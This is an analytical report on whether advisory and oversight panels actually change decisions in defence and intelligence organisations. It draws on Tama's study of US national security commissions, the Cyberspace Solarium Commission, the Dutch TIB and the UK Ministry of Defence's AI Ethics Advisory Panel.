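# When advisory panels change decisions inside security organisations

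## What advisory panels are, and how to tell influence from legitimation

An advisory panel is a group of people, some or all of them from outside an organisation, who give it advice that it is free to reject. A security organisation is one that keeps part of its work secret because that work concerns defence, intelligence, policing or dangerous technology. Those that have set up panels to advise on ethics, law and safety include armed forces, intelligence services, weapons laboratories and the companies that sell to them. Frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability, now appoint their own boards and reviewers, and must also decide how much power to give them.

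Some panels stopped or changed a programme. Others mainly lent their members' credibility to decisions that officials had already made. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart because both kinds have respected members, meet regularly and receive warm thanks from the organisation. The difference may depend on a panel's powers, and one way to find out is to compare panels with different powers.

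This report draws on three kinds of body. Defence ethics and science panels advise ministries and armed forces, usually on request and often in secret. Intelligence oversight bodies examine spy services, usually because a statute requires it. Company boards and reviewers are more varied. They include ethics boards that a company appoints and can dissolve, boards with legal power over the company, and outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test a lab's models or review its safety claims. A parliamentary committee and a company's ethics board have very unequal power, but both are expected to restrain an organisation that knows more than they do.

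### Advice, oversight and prior approval

Advice leaves the decision exactly where it was, as with the British Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which had no decision-making authority.

An oversight body has a legal right to examine an organisation and report on it, whether or not it can give orders. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, for example, oversees the policies, spending, administration and operations of the British intelligence agencies and sets its own agenda. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the two Houses of Parliament appoint the committee's nine members from among their own members, but the Prime Minister must nominate them first.

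Prior approval goes further, because the organisation may not act until the body agrees. In the Netherlands, a minister who has authorised a phone tap or a hack must ordinarily send the authorisation to the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), a commission whose rulings are binding, before the intelligence service can begin. In 2024 the TIB gave 4,445 rulings and found 159 authorisations unlawful, or 3.6% (TIB, 2025).

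The name on the door is a poor guide to any of this. "Board", "committee" and "council" turn up at every level of power.

### Why an organisation sets up a panel

The obvious reason for an organisation to seek expert advice is that it lacks knowledge, but Christina Boswell, a political scientist at Edinburgh, thinks this explains less than officials believe. Governments often commission research, ignore the findings and then commission more. The usual explanations for ignoring the findings are that voters wanted something else, that officials had no time to digest the work, or that the researchers wrote it badly. Boswell points out in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* that these may explain why governments ignore research, but not why they keep commissioning it.

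*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes three uses of expert knowledge, not all of which depend on its content. Knowledge is instrumental when an organisation uses it to solve a problem or improve what it does. It is legitimising when the organisation gains authority from being seen to consult experts, which can strengthen its claim to money or jurisdiction. It is substantiating when it lends weight to a position the organisation already holds, typically against rivals. From here on, legitimation covers both symbolic uses, the legitimising and the substantiating, and means using a panel's existence or approval to make a decision acceptable without letting the panel affect it.

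There is a nice instance of the substantiating use, or at least of the expectation of it, from the Vietnam War. In 1966 members of JASON, a group of scientists who advised the US Defense Department, studied whether the bombing of North Vietnam and the wider war of attrition were working. They found the data too uncertain to say. Seymour Deitchman, a defence analyst who worked with them, was present when they briefed John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence. Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, recalled that McNaughton was unhappy because the scientists had failed to prove he had a winning strategy; rethinking the strategy did not seem to occur to him. (Deitchman was writing almost forty years later, and warned readers about his memory.)

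Panels can also absorb blame. In *The return of the expert*, Boswell (2020) saw all three functions in the daily Covid-19 press conferences, where British ministers stood beside scientists. Boswell also saw an "insurance policy", because the scientific advice would be at fault if things went wrong. In *A Theory of Commission Influence*, Tama (2011) notes that politicians have further motives for creating temporary commissions, including defusing public pressure and heading off initiatives they dislike.

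Boswell suggests telling these uses apart by how closely the research fits the organisation's goals, whether decision-makers take it up, and how much publicity it gets. An organisation that wants to solve a problem ties the research to its goals and reads the results, but has little interest in publicity. One that wants legitimacy publicises the arrangement widely, though the research may drift from its goals and its decision-makers may not be involved. One that wants backing for a position chooses topics that match the points in dispute and publicises the findings that help its case.

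Boswell applied these signs to the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to improve policy with better data. The evidence came from nine interviews, a questionnaire that ten officials filled in, and three of the network's meetings. Few of the Commission's policy staff knew the network's studies. One study, on the reception of asylum seekers, came out after the relevant directive had taken effect. Meanwhile, the Commission paid for glossy brochures about the network and sent them to members of the European Parliament. Boswell concluded that the network had mainly provided legitimacy, at least in its early years, though senior managers later saw its potential for backing the Commission's preferred policies. This is one case, and Boswell picked it because symbolic use was likely there, so it is evidence that such use happens but little evidence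 of how often.

Publicity is the sign that applies least well to security organisations, because a panel's secrecy is only weak evidence that the organisation wants its advice. Boswell also stresses that organisations need legitimacy in the eyes of their own members. An intelligence service can show a classified opinion to uneasy staff, or to a minister who has to sign something.

### A working test of influence

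An official's reason for appointing a panel doesn't determine whether it influences decisions. Even a panel appointed in good faith may change nothing, and *Studying expert influence* (Christensen 2022) points out that commissions appointed for symbolic reasons can still have influence. The paper adds that scholars have had serious trouble telling Boswell's functions apart in practice. Christensen prefers to study influence directly, and defines it as the ability of experts to shape a policy decision in line with the preferences their knowledge gives them. The standard method is process-tracing, in which a researcher establishes what the experts and everyone else wanted at the start, whether the experts reached the decision-makers, what they argued, how the decision-makers responded, and how closely the final decision matched what the experts wanted.

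A shorter version of that procedure will do for comparing panels. A panel influenced a decision if

1. the organisation had a plan,
2. the panel objected to it or proposed a change,
3. the plan then changed in the direction the panel wanted, and
4. no other pressure explains the change equally well.

In a hypothetical case, an army plans to install software at its checkpoints to match drivers' faces against a watch list. Its ethics panel tells it to wait until someone has measured how often the software picks out the wrong person. If the army postpones the installation and commissions the measurement, and nobody else had asked for either, the panel's advice counts as influence rather than legitimation.

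The "plan" might instead have been a slide in a contractor's sales pitch, for which the army had never set aside any money. If the panel condemned the software and the army never installed it, the panel would not have stopped anything. Or the plan might have been real, but the panel only asked some good questions and noted its interest in the minutes. Its members may sincerely remember being against the idea, even though they did not object. Or the panel might have objected and the army accepted the objection in full, but then renamed the software a driver verification aid and installed it on the original date. Or the installation might have been delayed by a year, but the finance ministry had cut the checkpoint budget the week before the panel met.

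The budget cut is the hard case to judge, and most real cases resemble it. Several pressures tend to favour the same decision, and, as Christensen warns, a decision that matches what experts wanted may reflect the influence of somebody else who wanted the same thing. The best approach is probably to look at the details of the change. A budget cut explains a delay, but not why the army would spend some of its remaining money on measuring errors. If the army did that, the panel deserves credit for the measurement even if it deserves none for the delay.

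"Plan" also needs a broad reading, because Christensen counts it as influence when experts successfully defend an existing policy against pressure for change. Suppose the army had been about to drop the rule that a soldier checks every match, and the panel talked it out of doing so. The plan was to drop the rule, so keeping it counts as influence even though nothing appears to have changed.

### Two difficulties of attribution

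JASON's best-known study shows how hard the test can be to apply when the advice is secret. The same summer that McNaughton heard about the bombing, four JASON scientists examined the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. One of them, the physicist Freeman Dyson, explained why in an interview (Dyson, 2003, *What is JASON?*). He said that a senior officer with access to President Johnson had remarked at a party that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time", and the scientists could not tell whether this was a joke. They deliberately left ethics out of the report to protect its credibility, and argued on military grounds that the war offered no plausible targets for such weapons and that American forces were far more vulnerable to them than the enemy.

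The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it is unclear whether the report had anything to do with that. Levi wrote in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that the option "was shelved after" the four had made their case, which gives the order of events but does not show that the report influenced the outcome. Levi also conceded that nobody knows how seriously anyone had considered the option.

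It is doubtful that there was a plan. Deitchman remembered military planners talking fairly often about dropping "a few nukes" on the mountain passes into Laos, but he could vouch only for the talk, and Dyson knew of no evidence that anyone had seriously considered first use. The objection is beyond dispute. Deitchman heard no more such talk when he returned to the Pentagon that autumn, and inferred that the study had worked. His interviewer, Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, replied that in February 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for planners to look at nuclear options for relieving the besieged base at Khe Sanh. Another possible explanation is that senior officials already thought nuclear weapons were a bad idea. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research director before becoming secretary of the Air Force in 1965, told Hayes that he could not recall being briefed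 on the report but believed he would have agreed with it at the time.

Nobody can show that the case passes the test. Weinberg, another of the report's authors, wrote in *What is JASON?*, "I never learned whether our report had any effect." The Pentagon took 19 years to answer the request for the report's release, according to *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times.

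Another idea from the same summer was a barrier of sensors and air strikes against the supply routes from the north. By Deitchman's account, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, arrived at the briefing with pages of the report already marked, asked mainly about the barrier, and decided to go ahead although the scientists gave it about one chance in twenty. This case comes much closer to passing the test. McNamara's impatience with the bombing explains why he wanted an alternative, but it doesn't explain as well why he chose this one. Adopting a proposal produces orders and equipment that can be traced, whereas advice against doing something leaves very little evidence, and much of the advice ethics panels give is of that kind.

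The other difficulty is that staff who know a panel will object to a proposal may never write it down. If such deterrence is common, the most effective panel could have an empty record, because process-tracing would have no decision to trace. A useless panel also has an empty record, and its members can also claim to have deterred proposals.

The figures from the Dutch commission, the TIB, give a partial view of this, because it sees every request that ministers approve for the powers it reviews. In late 2023 it refused requests to sample a new type of internet cable traffic. The services submitted amended versions in May 2024, which it approved. In another case the TIB questioned the civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, about a defect in its legal authority, and the AIVD withdrew the request. The AIVD later tried again through the urgent procedure, which the TIB ruled it had used unlawfully.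 A count of refusals alone would miss the amendments and the withdrawal. The refusal rate is also hard to interpret. It fell from 4.4% in 2023 to 3.6% in 2024, and the TIB had no ready explanation. The services may have learned which requests would fail, or the commission may have become easier to satisfy.

A claim that a panel deterred a proposal needs evidence, such as a draft that someone amended or withdrew, or testimony from a person who would otherwise have made the proposal. Without such evidence, it is fair to conclude only that the influence of a panel with an empty record is unproven, not that it had none.

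### The powers that might explain the difference

Some powers affect whether a panel can change a plan at all, and some mainly affect whether anyone outside can tell that it did.

- The mandate is the written statement of which questions a panel may consider and at what stage.
- Access is the right to see documents, systems, sites and staff, including material the organisation would rather withhold.
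- A publication right lets a panel release its findings without the consent of the organisation it examined.
- A duty to reply obliges the organisation to accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, by a deadline.
- A veto is a power to stop an action by refusing approval.
- Control over members is the power to appoint and dismiss them, which may belong to the organisation itself or to somebody else, such as a parliament.

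## What counts of adopted recommendations show

The quickest way to compare panels is to count how many of their recommendations the government adopted. Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, did this for all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He found that they had more influence than commissions are usually thought to have.

### Tama's 51 commissions

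Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, defines a commission as a temporary panel that Congress or the executive branch sets up to give advice, that includes at least one private citizen, and that must report within four years. He gauged influence partly by checking whether the government adopted a commission's main proposals, wholly or in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95, according to a set of reviews of the book, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012). The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

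In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2011) tested whether commissions had more impact if they followed a crisis (a disaster or government scandal), if the executive branch created them, or if they had a narrow mandate. He also tested the rival explanation that impact depends on expertise. All three conditions predicted influence, the crisis most strongly, and political credibility mattered more than specialised knowledge. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws average adoption rates from Tama's work. For commissions that the executive created in response to a crisis, about half of the recommendations were implemented. For those without a crisis, around 31% were fully adopted. The gap may be a little misleading, since "implemented" and "fully adopted" may not mean the same thing.

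Tama's explanation is that a crisis makes the existing arrangements unpopular without settling what should replace them. If respected people from both parties then agree on a proposal, politicians can unite behind it. Executive commissions can start sooner, while the pressure lasts, and tend to be less polarised. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and then to lobby for what they agreed on. Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, notes that more than two-thirds of the commissions reported unanimously. These are only tendencies, and the 9/11 Commission scored highest even though it had a broad mandate and was created by Congress. Tama attributes its score partly to its unanimity and its long public campaign.

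*U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013) later extended the data to January 2009. The article *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* uses this longer series and again finds that commissions often lead to reform after a crisis. It adds that presidents can use commissions to assert power over agencies, because the reforms tend to centralise decisions.

The Robb-Silberman Commission is a good example. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told Congress that he had found no evidence of any. Within days President George W. Bush appointed a commission to examine the intelligence agencies' failings, mainly, in Tama's view, to defuse the political pressure. The commission reported in March 2005 with 74 proposals. Bush ordered agency heads to explain how they would carry out each one, and his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend,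 met them frequently to press them on the proposals they resisted. One proposal was to combine the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into a new service and give the director of national intelligence authority over its budget. The FBI's director opposed it, but within a year the FBI had a national security branch along those lines.

The four-part test makes this a strong case of influence. The White House had not considered so large a reorganisation before the commission reported, and a senior FBI official, whose agency had fought the change, told Tama that it happened because the commission had prompted Bush to press for it. But the commission's mandate did not cover how the White House had handled the intelligence, which was the Democrats' chief complaint. The commission therefore changed the agencies while also protecting the president politically. An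 adoption count does not measure that protection, because it includes only recommendations the commission had the authority to make.

### The case that commissions are political cover

Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to Presidents Carter and Clinton, used to joke that a new president should blame his predecessor for the first crisis and appoint a commission for the second. Kenneth Kitts reached a similar view after studying five national security commissions, which he described as damage control that helps a president deflect criticism and stay in charge of policy. Amy Zegart reviewed twelve commissions and task forces that examined intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the attacks of September 2001. Most of them agreed that the agencies needed reorganising, but little changed.

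Zegart and Tama disagree less than they appear to. Tama accepts that politicians often create commissions to avoid hard decisions, but argues that the commissions can have an effect anyway. He also expects commissions to achieve little without a crisis, and there was none for most of the period Zegart studied. They still differ on how to judge a commission. Zegart asks whether agencies carried out the recommendations, whereas Tama asks only whether the government adopted them, on the grounds that a commission has usually disbanded by the time anyone carries them out. Tama's standard is fair to the commissioners, but Zegart's is better for finding out whether advice changes what a security organisation does.

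Tama's explanation rests on the credibility of commissions, which is also in some doubt. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments on public reactions to different kinds of presidential action. The results challenge the belief that people see commissions as more credible or effective, and suggest that a president can use one to look active and avoid a backlash for doing nothing. Politicians may still respond to a bipartisan report even if voters don't.

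Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer who shared the sceptical view, was "at least partly convinced" by Tama's book. He thought its standard for success was rather low, though he did not consider this a weakness. His example was the Crowe panel, which investigated the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Tama counts the panel as a success because it led to more money for embassy security. Yet neither the bombings nor the panel changed how Americans saw the threat from international terrorism, as the 9/11 Commission later argued.

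Loch Johnson, another of the reviewers, doubted the ratings. A commission on terrorism under Paul Bremer scored 3.08, even though the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored lower, at 2.78, although Johnson, who is not a neutral judge because he was Aspin's assistant on it, credits it with many quiet improvements inside the agencies. Some scores were based on as few as two interviews, and the median was six. Tama responds that officials know about changes outsiders cannot see and will have taken them into account. That is plausible, but some of the raters had also served on the commissions, and people are usually reluctant to say that a year of their own work achieved nothing.

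### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in a 2018 defence act to propose a strategy against cyberattacks. Tama's findings implied that few of its recommendations would be adopted, because it was a congressional commission, its subject was broad and no particular crisis had prompted it. It published 82 recommendations in March 2020, and the government had wholly or partly implemented 58% of them within two years, by FDD's count.

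Much of this was due to good preparation. The commission turned 54 of the recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, and some of its members sat on the congressional committees that could advance the drafts. The annual defence bill that followed contained 22 of the commission's provisions.

A successor project at FDD has tracked the recommendations every year. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) gives these figures:

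| Status | What a recommendation needs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | A law, an executive order or other definitive action | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing or partial implementation | Partial adoption, or a place in a bill or order with a clear path to approval | 32% | 34% |
| On track | Consideration for a bill, order or policy, or other signs of progress | 12% | 17% |

The adoption rate for 2025 was 35%, 69% or 86%, depending on how many rows are included. Less than two weeks before this report came out, the FDD memo put the share implemented at three-quarters. Neither year's figures reach that level unless partial adoption is counted. The strictest figure, 35%, is only four percentage points above the 31% average for commissions without a crisis, though the periods and definitions differ.

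FDD blames the fall from 48% partly on staff and budget cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency and a reorganisation that scattered the State Department's cyber experts. A government can adopt a recommendation and later remove the people carrying it out. The trackers' report of a decline is fairly believable because they are continuing the commission's own work and have good reason to count generously.

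### How 18 out of 20 can change nothing

Suppose an intelligence service plans to buy phone-location records for everyone in the country, keep them for five years and let any analyst search them. Its advisory panel makes 20 recommendations. Eighteen are for things like a training course, a glossary, a named senior officer and a quarterly meeting. In the other two, the panel recommends that a judge approve each search for a citizen's movements, and that after 30 days the service delete the records of anyone it isn't investigating.

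The service adopts the 18 recommendations and rejects the other two. It can truthfully announce that it has adopted 90% of its panel's recommendations. Its analysts have taken a course, but the service still buys the same records, keeps them for five years, and lets the same analysts search them without asking anyone.

Suppose also that seven of the 18 came from the service's own staff, who had booked the course before they mentioned it to the panel. The panel can then take credit for at most eleven changes, none of which affects what the service collects or who can search it. If the panel had made only the two recommendations that mattered, its adoption rate would have been zero and the programme would have been the same. And if the service offered to delete the records after four years and eleven months, a generous scorer could count that as partial adoption, which would raise the rate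 to 95%.

Real counts have the same weaknesses in milder forms. Easy recommendations tend to be adopted first, and creating an office is often easier than giving it power over existing ones. The 9/11 Commission's main proposal was a director of national intelligence. Congress created the post but, as Johnson describes, withheld meaningful authority over budgets and staff after the Defense Department complained. The Solarium Commission proposed a national cyber director, and Congress created the post within a year. Nearly five years later, FDD was still asking for the director to have real power over agencies' cyber spending.

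Scorers also tend to count partly adopted recommendations as adopted. The 9/11 Commission wanted a national counterterrorism centre that would plan joint operations and assign tasks to agencies such as the CIA and the FBI. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) lists this recommendation as adopted but notes that the centre never took on the full operational role the commission had envisioned. Another result of the commission's work, a privacy and civil liberties board, was "virtually invisible" under both Bush and Obama, according to Glenn Hastedt (2012).

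Some adopted recommendations already had support inside government. Tama found that most commission proposals were old ideas. The proposal for a national intelligence director, for instance, dates back at least to a 1971 report. He argues that an old idea may make no progress until a respected commission endorses it. His example is the commission that reported in 1983 on the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, opposed keeping American troops in Lebanon, and former officials said that the report strengthened his position and hastened the withdrawal. In Boswell's terms this was a substantiating use of experts, but it still affected the decision. It takes interviews to establish such an effect, because an adoption count doesn't distinguish proposals that tipped an argument from those that officials were about to carry out anyway.

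Four of the Solarium Commission's 14 members came from the executive branch, and one of its directors told FDD that "every recommendation was created with political compromise in mind". Where members could not agree, they considered whether a divisive proposal was worth including. This is probably a sensible way to get laws passed, but it also means that some of the proposals most likely to fail were never counted.

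### How far the findings apply to standing panels

Tama's study of temporary commissions left out the ad hoc panels set up by standing bodies such as the Defense Science Board, though those panels are more like an ethics panel than the commissions are. All 51 commissions had only advisory power, so the data cannot show whether a veto would have made any of them more influential. Tama also excluded the commissions on closing military bases, because the president and Congress had to accept or reject their recommendations without revision. A rule like that would have stopped the intelligence service from adopting the 18 recommendations without the other two.

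The finding about crises probably carries over best. Officials who ignored a standing panel may well listen to it after a scandal, when it has the advantage of already being in place. Something similar happened with the Hart-Rudman Commission. In January 2001 it warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency, but hardly anyone took notice. After the September attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced legislation based on the proposal, and the new department came into being in November 2002. It helped that the report was public, because a secret panel's old advice is useful in a crisis only if someone with the right clearance remembers it.

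The advantage Tama found for commissions created by the executive applies less well to standing panels appointed by an organisation's own leaders. He attributed it to faster appointment and less partisan division, and speed of appointment hardly matters for a panel that already exists. Standing panels may also lack the political balance that gives commissions their credibility. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020) examined the campaign donations of more than a thousand randomly chosen members of federal advisory committees over 21 years. The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, although the law requires them to be fairly balanced.

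Lobbying is also harder for standing panels. The 9/11 commissioners kept campaigning with private money after their commission closed, when they had no appointment left to lose. Members of a standing panel usually hope the organisation will consult them again, and secrecy may prevent them from saying publicly what they recommended.

The finding about narrow mandates could even mislead if applied to standing panels. A commission with a narrow mandate has fewer issues to agree on and fewer interests to satisfy, and it can still examine the matter it was created to examine. A standing panel with a narrow mandate, however, may never see the programme that most needs examining.

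## Mandate: advising on principles or reviewing programmes

The mandate of the British Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel covered almost every subject but did not include reviewing particular programmes. In the panel's 2020 terms of reference, the ministry invited "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on all the principles, policies and frameworks relevant to ethical AI in defence, for office software as well as weapons. But the terms did not require anyone to bring the panel a programme at any stage. Members could, for example, discuss how much control a person should have over a weapon, but they had no say in whether a particular weapon met the standard.

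Officials also ran the panel. The ministry's most senior civil servant, the Permanent Secretary, was to chair it, rule on members' conflicts of interest and advise ministers on AI ethics policy. Four other senior officials had seats, and outsiders joined by invitation. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit drafted the principles the panel was there to criticise. It was also the panel's secretariat, so it supplied the briefing and took the minutes.

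Under its terms, the panel could hold at most one formal meeting a quarter, and members were expected to give about two hours in that time. It met eleven times between March 2021 and December 2025, compared with about twenty if it had met every quarter. Three of the gaps between meetings lasted roughly nine months. If meetings usually took between an hour and a half and two hours, the panel spent about 20 hours in session in total.

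### What the panel changed in the principles

After consulting more than 120 people for over a year, officials brought five draft principles to the first meeting. The minutes, in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), include many speakers' initials, so readers can trace some of the comments through to the final text. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the principle of humanity was so uncontroversial that it might distract from the rest. Richard Moyes, who runs the weapons campaign group Article 36, agreed that the principle was a problem and said it overlapped with the law of war. Taddeo also thought the draft confused accountability with responsibility, and several members wanted human control to become a separate principle.

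The ministry published its principles in June 2022. The names, which also appear in *The UK's AI Principles*, can be set beside the draft.

| Draft, March 2021 | Published, June 2022 | What members had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Human-centricity | Less overlap with the law of war, clearer wording |
| Accountability | Responsibility | Responsibility as the basis of accountability, with control as a separate principle |
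| Explainability and understanding | Understanding | More on what different uses would require |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | Less stress on bias, a wider idea of harm, a more positive name |
| Reliability | Reliability | No reference to trust |

The first two changes fit what members wanted, but human control stayed within the principle on responsibility instead of getting its own. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record that officials redrafted the text for the second meeting, where members raised further points about national law, military necessity and environmental damage. By the third meeting, in October, officials were reporting only "minor wording changes" in response to members' written comments.

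By the four-part test, the panel probably influenced the wording. Members objected to parts of the draft, and some of those parts changed in the direction they wanted. They don't deserve all the credit, because officials had themselves asked whether the humanity principle was distinct enough from the law of war, and many other people had commented on the drafts. In the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), officials called the panel "instrumental" in developing the principles. That seems fair, but there is no sign that any system changed along with the document.

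Members did not always push for restraint. Merel Ekelhof, who was on exchange at the US Defense Department's AI centre, thought the draft made the principles sound like burdens, and wanted them to enable effective and ethical AI. At the fourth meeting, in July 2022, a member argued that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". The campaign group Drone Wars UK, which obtained the early papers under freedom of information law, replied in *Military AI* (2023) that principles which never obstruct unethical conduct are pointless. The two views can be reconciled, since a clear rule can speed up most projects and still stop those that break it. But someone has to apply the rule to individual projects, which the panel's mandate did not cover.

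### Case studies in place of programmes

In March 2021 the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) showed the panel how the principles might apply to a set of use cases. Members asked whether existing procurement rules would already catch the failures described, and whether the risks focused too much on operations and too little on design and commissioning. They were right to ask about commissioning, because most of the choices about a system are made before it is in operation. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) explained that the CDEI's early research had suggested an ethical framework should cover a system's whole life, starting with procurement.

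At the third meeting, members discussed the need to check that current projects were following the principles, and whether an independent body could do this, according to the Ministry of Defence's October minutes. Such a body would have had a mandate to review projects, which the panel lacked.

The panel came closer to reviewing real programmes in September 2023, when it heard a summary of ethics workshops that the CDEI had held with three AI project teams. The CDEI, rather than the panel, put the ethical questions to the teams. One team was working on command and control, and another on predicting where service personnel would be redeployed. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), the teams found the workshops a useful prompt for discussion, and the CDEI recommended more guidance on when and how to consider ethics during development.

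In January 2024 Peter Lee, a member of the panel, presented a university project to build drones that would help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. The team regularly filled in an ethics checklist, and the discussion covered overloaded medics, jammed communications and the danger of trusting the machine too much. But the project was a proof of concept with public research funding, and the ministry was not waiting for the panel's answer before buying anything.

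The tenth meeting, in February 2025, consisted mainly of three presentations on AI agents, followed by a preview of AI ethics playing cards. Officials planned to present an analysis of the first assurance statements from across the armed forces at the next meeting. That meeting took place almost ten months later and dealt mainly with an update to AI policy and an outside researcher's paper on software that helps choose targets. The Ministry of Defence's published *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) contain no discussion of the assurance statements.

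All of this may have educated the officials in the room, but a case study, unlike a review, doesn't require anyone to act. Drone Wars UK has since listed 26 important British programmes that use AI for warfighting, in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). They include Project Asgard, which is meant to give the army AI-enabled strikes, and a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons. The panel's mandate gave officials no reason to bring it any of these programmes for a decision.

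### Taddeo's evidence to the House of Lords

Taddeo described the panel to a House of Lords committee on 27 April 2023, eight days after its fifth meeting. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked whether she was comfortable serving on a body that published so little. In her reply, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*, she supported the panel and called it a good effort in the right direction. But she said its meetings lasted an hour and a half, and on many issues "we did not even scratch the surface". She said members had so far received drafts and given feedback.

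Taddeo also wanted a board with "a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations". She feared that practitioners left alone with the principles would turn them into simple operational measures and miss cases where one principle had to be weighed against another. She held research funding from the ministry's own laboratory, so she was hardly hostile to the ministry.

She also took the idea to the panel. Her proposed ethics board would decide how far a use of AI could fall short of each ethical requirement, and would allow less leeway where the risks were greater. In January 2024 officials told members that the paper "set out a useful vision" and said they were considering its lessons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2024). They also suggested more case studies and a chance for members to advise on the Defence AI Centre's activities.

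By then the Lords committee had reported. The ministry said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case", as Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) noted. After parliamentary pressure, the ministry agreed to publish the panel's minutes, which members had wanted for some time, but it did not give the panel power over programmes.

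Drone Wars UK saw the ministry's commitment fading as senior officials handed the role of chair to their subordinates. The evidence for this is mixed, because the Permanent Secretary chaired the first meeting and a director general the fifth, but the Second Permanent Secretary was chairing again in January 2024 and February 2025. The shortage of meetings is stronger evidence. In December 2025 members were still asking for more of them, and officials promised a plan to hold them regularly. The officials also said that they had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future, because of a reorganisation of the ministry.

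### What became binding, and what replaced the panel

The principles eventually became rules in 2024, when the ministry published JSP 936, a set of policy directives. It requires each part of defence to have a senior officer responsible for AI and to provide statements of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated an officer, from the Army to the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. Over half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described its progress as "formative", which is reasonable for a system about a year old.

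This partly provides the checks on current projects that members had raised in 2021, but the checks are not independent, because the officers belong to the organisations they report on. The officers must make sure that proper processes exist, but they leave the assurance of individual systems to project teams and technical experts. An Army officer is better placed than an outside professor to find out what the Army is building, but is also more likely to need the Army's goodwill to get a next posting.

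In June 2026, during London Tech Week, the UK government launched a taskforce to get AI to the front line faster. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. The announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, also introduced an AI Expert Advisory Group of "technical, frontier, ethical and operational delivery experts", to be built "on the foundations" of the ethics panel.

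Drone Wars UK says that the new group replaced the panel. Ministers did not put it that way, and gave no reason for closing the panel or any criticism of its work. Their stated purpose was to keep embedding the panel's approach as the use of AI grew. The mix of members suggests that they wanted more advice on making AI work, with ethics as one subject among four. The announcement gave the group no power to examine the taskforce's projects before they went ahead, which is where such a power would have been most useful. (The Chief of the Defence Staff did promise that the taskforce would not be "just another piece of window dressing".)

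The principles remained in use after the panel's regular work ended. In April 2026 a minister, Luke Pollard, faced a parliamentary question about whether AI companies under contract could be legally required to operate fully autonomous lethal systems or mass surveillance. He replied that the ministry bought AI in line with its legal obligations and "our published Ethical Principles", according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). He could cite the principles because they were public and general, but they were too general to settle the question. That summer the Financial Times reported that the military was looking at allowing lethal strikes without human approval. A principle that calls for clearly defined means of human control can be read as forbidding such strikes, or as requiring only that someone define the control in advance.

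### American and French principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon then chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, went through a similar process faster and with a clearer result. After 15 months of work that included public meetings, the board approved five principles in October 2019: AI in defence should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, adopted all five in February 2020.

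Esper kept all five headings, so a count of adopted principles would be five out of five, but he loosened some of the text. The board had wanted the department to avoid unintended bias that could harm people, and the department committed to minimising it. The board had also wanted a person or an automatic mechanism to be able to shut down systems that began to escalate a conflict unexpectedly. The adopted version kept the ability to shut down systems that behaved in unintended ways, but dropped the references to escalation and automatic shutdown.

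In January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to require that those using AI be consistent with the principles. The board's advice thus shaped a binding rule for one class of weapon, though other officials wrote the rule and the board did not review the weapons. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Pete Hegseth rejected "utopian idealism" about responsible AI and ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". The department was now to negotiate away suppliers' own ethical limits, and the board, which had finished advising on principles six years earlier, was in no position to object.

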